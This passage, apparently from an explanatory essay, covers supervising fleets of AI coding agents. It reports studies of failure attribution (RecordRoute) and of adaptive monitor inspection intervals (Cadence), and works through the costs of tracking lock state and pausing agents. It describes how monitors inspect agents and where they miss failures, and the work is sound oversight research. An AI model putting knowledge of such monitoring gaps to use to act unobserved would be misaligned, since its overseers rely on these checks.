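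This depends on finding the right record. On the natural failures in TraceElephant, RecordRoute identified the correct step only 27.06% of the time, so in most cases a close reading would have started in the wrong place. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent frameworks that were not in its training data, it found 49.03% of the faulty steps overall, about the same as always choosing the last step (49.38%).

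RecordRoute works only after a run has failed, but it takes about nine milliseconds, so a supervisor could use a similar method while the agents run. That method would have to choose more than one record for failures between agents, because no single record shows both that agent 5 renamed a function and that agent 9 was still using the old name.

### Returning to a coarser model

The method from model checking only splits states. A supervisor with limited attention also has to merge them again, or it will end up with a detailed model of every problem it has encountered.

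Wang, Ye and colleagues study a simple version of this decision by varying how often a monitor inspects one coding agent. They divided 300 tasks by whether the agent had solved them without a monitor. On the 155 it had failed, the agent succeeded 23.87% of the time when the monitor inspected it every 3 steps and 14.19% when it did so every 15 steps. On the 145 it had solved, the agent succeeded at least 88.28% of the time at every interval, and sparse inspection used about a third fewer tokens. No fixed interval suits both kinds of task, and a supervisor doesn't know in advance which kind it is watching.

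The monitor Cadence changes the interval between inspections while the agent runs. At each inspection, a language model assesses whether the agent is broadly on track. If it is, Cadence gives some advice and lengthens the interval by a fixed amount, up to a maximum. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the agent's next step before it runs, requests another and returns to the shortest interval. With a shortest interval of 3 steps, an increase of 2 and a maximum of 9, the intervals for an agent that stays on track would be 3, 5, 7, 9 and 9 steps, and one serious mistake would return the interval to 3.

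With Cadence, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone, and another solved 47 more. Cadence also did better than the other monitors in the comparison. Much of the gain over working alone probably came from the advice itself, so these figures don't show how much the changing interval contributed.

The supervisor of the coding agents could treat its extra labels in the same way. After breaking the deadlock, it could keep recording who holds each lock until merges had gone normally for an hour, then record this less often, and then go back to counting. If another deadlock occurred, it would restore the full detail immediately.

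Whether a supervisor should return to the coarse model depends on how much work the detail takes. Suppose that under the coarse model each deadlock holds up five agents for ten minutes, wasting 50 agent-minutes. If a person has to watch the lock table for 48 minutes a day to prevent this, and their time is worth no more than an agent's, the extra detail is worthwhile at about one deadlock a day. A person's time is probably worth more, so deadlocks would have to be more frequent. A program can check the table with almost no computation, so it might as well keep the detail permanently.

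Switching also takes time, and a new label doesn't cover anything that happened before the switch. If the supervisor starts to record who holds each lock, the current entries are enough to find a deadlock. But if it starts to record which files each agent has read, it will miss the old code that agent 9 read ten minutes earlier. The fleet should therefore save more than the supervisor looks at. Twenty agents that each wrote 40 tokens a second would produce roughly 12 megabytes of text an hour, which is too much for anyone to read but easy to store. Their inputs would take more space, but a program could save each version of a file once and record which agents read it.

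The agents also keep working while the supervisor inspects them, so a burst of calls may be over before the supervisor finishes reading. Cadence avoids this by delaying the agent's next step during an inspection. Pausing all twenty agents for five minutes would waste 100 agent-minutes, twice as many as the deadlock in the example wasted, so the supervisor should pause only the agents it is examining. It should also avoid pausing an agent that holds the merge lock, because every agent in the queue would have to wait too.
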